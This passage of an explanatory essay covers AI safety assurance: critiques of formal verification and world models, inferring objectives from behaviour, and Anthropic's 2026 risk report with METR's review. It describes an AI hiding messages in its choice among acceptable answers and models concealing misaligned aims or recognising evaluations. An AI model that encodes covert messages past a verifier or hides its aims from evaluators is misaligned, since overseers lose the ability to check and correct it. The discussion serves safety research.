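Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they had not proved that it would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so such a proof would not cover the other 80 percent.

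Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be especially hard to model because they involve people. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must show that the world model matches reality instead of showing directly that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time examining specific threats. He also says that a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. The 2026 competition results are consistent with this, since even the largest network listed earlier was far smaller. But a verifier that checks each output instead of the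 whole network avoids much of this second objection.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how accurate the world model has to be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An aircraft that receives ten steering commands a second goes through 6,000 steps in ten minutes. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 55 percent chance of safety over that time. Raising this to 99 percent would require an ε of about 1 in 600,000. The true chance could be higher, because the formula gives a lower limit.

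Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because people may be unable to build or check the model such an AI uses.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, adds that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells, without anyone having to simulate the human body, though it would also refuse sequences for some useful gene therapies. This answers Dickson's example well, but someone still has to show that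 the check covers every dangerous way into a cell.

The same reply discusses an AI that hides a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If eight answers would pass the verifier, the choice can convey three bits of information. The reply proposes requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, so the reply also suggests a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

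These are ways to contain a system whose objective is unknown, and the reply claims no more than that. It describes the approach as "a high security containment solution" and says it is not concerned with guiding or changing an AI's goals. It says the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and a better one for power grids and supply chains.

Progress has been fastest on proofs. According to the reply, success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, rose from 26 to 63 percent in a year, and AI has become much better at formal mathematics since then. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that many of the hardest problems are in modeling and specification. The closed-loop work described earlier is consistent with his view, since tools still struggle to verify even simple simulated vehicles.

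### Inferring a task from behavior

Assured Autonomy helped fund research on inferring an objective from behavior. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for inferring a specification from a few examples of an agent performing a task. The paper's acknowledgments list the program among several funders. The method was for teaching robots, but an auditor could also apply it to a controller, using the controller's own runs as the demonstrations.

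The method starts with a list of candidate specifications. For each one it estimates a, the share of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate, and r, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. With N demonstrations, the candidate's score is

N · [ a · ln(a / r) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − r)) ]

The score is high if the demonstrations satisfy the candidate much more often than chance would explain. If every demonstration satisfies it, the score is N · ln(1/r). Each candidate's probability is approximately proportional to e raised to its score.

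This example uses invented values of r to show how the method might work for the aircraft that follows the paint. The first five runs are on ordinary runways and the sixth is on the repainted one.

| Candidate | Chance of success with random steering | Score after five runs | Score after six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the runway | 20% | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Stay within 2 meters of the paint | 1% | 23.0 | 27.6 |
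| Stay within 2 meters of the tire marks | 1% | 23.0 | 20.3 |

The first five runs give good evidence that the aircraft is doing more than staying on the runway, but they leave the paint and tire-mark explanations equally probable. More runs on ordinary runways would never favor one over the other. After the single run on the repainted runway, the paint explanation is about 1,500 times as probable as the tire-mark explanation.

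Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a robot in a grid world with lava, water, drying tiles and chargers. The robot already had instructions to recharge and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations that also followed another rule, to dry off before recharging if the robot had been in water. The program searched 930 candidate rules and found exactly the right one in about 95 seconds.

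They also illustrated how an objective inferred as a reward can go wrong. A standard method learned a reward that led an agent safely around lava to a charger. When they removed one charger from the map, the same reward made a path through the lava the best choice. A specification that forbids entering lava would still apply on the new map.

The method can find only objectives on its list of candidates. People gave the grid-world robot the features it could use, such as red for lava and blue for water. If an auditor of the taxiing aircraft listed paint but not tire marks, the method would choose paint for both controllers after the ordinary runs. The list also has to exclude overly narrow candidates. When two candidates fit every demonstration, the method chooses the one that random actions satisfy less often, so it would choose a rule that describes the exact recorded movements over the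 true objective.

Seshia's group later improved the approach. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gave a much faster way to estimate how probable each specification is. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presented a method that searched an infinite set of possible tasks and could identify the right one from one or two expert demonstrations.

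### What behavior can't settle

Even an auditor who knew what the second aircraft would do on every possible runway could not be certain of its objective. When it follows old tire marks away from the new line, it may be aiming for the marks and steering well, or aiming for the line and mistaking the marks for it. It may even be trying to get away from the marks and always choosing the worst possible command. All three explanations can predict the same steering in every situation.

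Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They divide an agent into a reward R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

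Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, also fails to identify the agent's objectives. A planner and a reward together produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short addition to the policy is enough to produce an empty explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, so empty explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the explanation in which the agent always fails to get what it wants is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

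To infer an agent's objectives, observers have to assume something about how rational it is, and they can't get that assumption from observation alone. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state their assumption explicitly. Their score is the same for a specification and its opposite, so by that score a robot that always avoids lava could just as well be trying to enter it and always failing. They rule this out by assuming that the agent does at least as well as it would by acting at random.

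Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI that tries to learn what people want. If such an AI made a wrong inference, it might work directly against the people it was supposed to help, which could be disastrous. The problem is less serious for an auditor who only wants to predict what a controller will do, since all the explanations make the same predictions.

The choice between explanations can still matter when engineers change the system. A better camera might fix a controller that mistakes rubber for paint, but not one that aims for rubber. Evidence from inside the network could help, for example by showing whether it distinguishes the two. Auditors also see only a small sample of a system's behavior. The CoinRun agent seemed to pursue the coin until researchers moved it, and the mistaken inference about its goal came from missing observations rather than from the ambiguity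 that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Ruling out misaligned aims in current models

Companies that build general-purpose models can't measure anything as simple as distance from a line, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure as an assurance case. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and still unknown. The supporting evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

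Each of the four supporting claims is weaker than the main one. In two of them, such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but a model that was good at hiding its aims might undermine more than one of them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

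Another claim in the report is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The taxiing aircraft's assurance case would depend on the same kind of claim, that the important hazards had been identified. Anthropic also judges that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have unknown, pervasive misalignment. That judgment gives far weaker assurance than a proved limit that holds whatever the system is pursuing.

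Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. An engineer who had seen the two aircraft only on ordinary runways would have the same difficulty.

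METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its risk report, and they describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

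Anthropic engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes. They expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who have only a company's report can judge whether the evidence in it supports its conclusions, but they can't look for evidence the report leaves out. Someone who read only the second aircraft's assurance case would have the same problem, because it doesn't mention tire marks.
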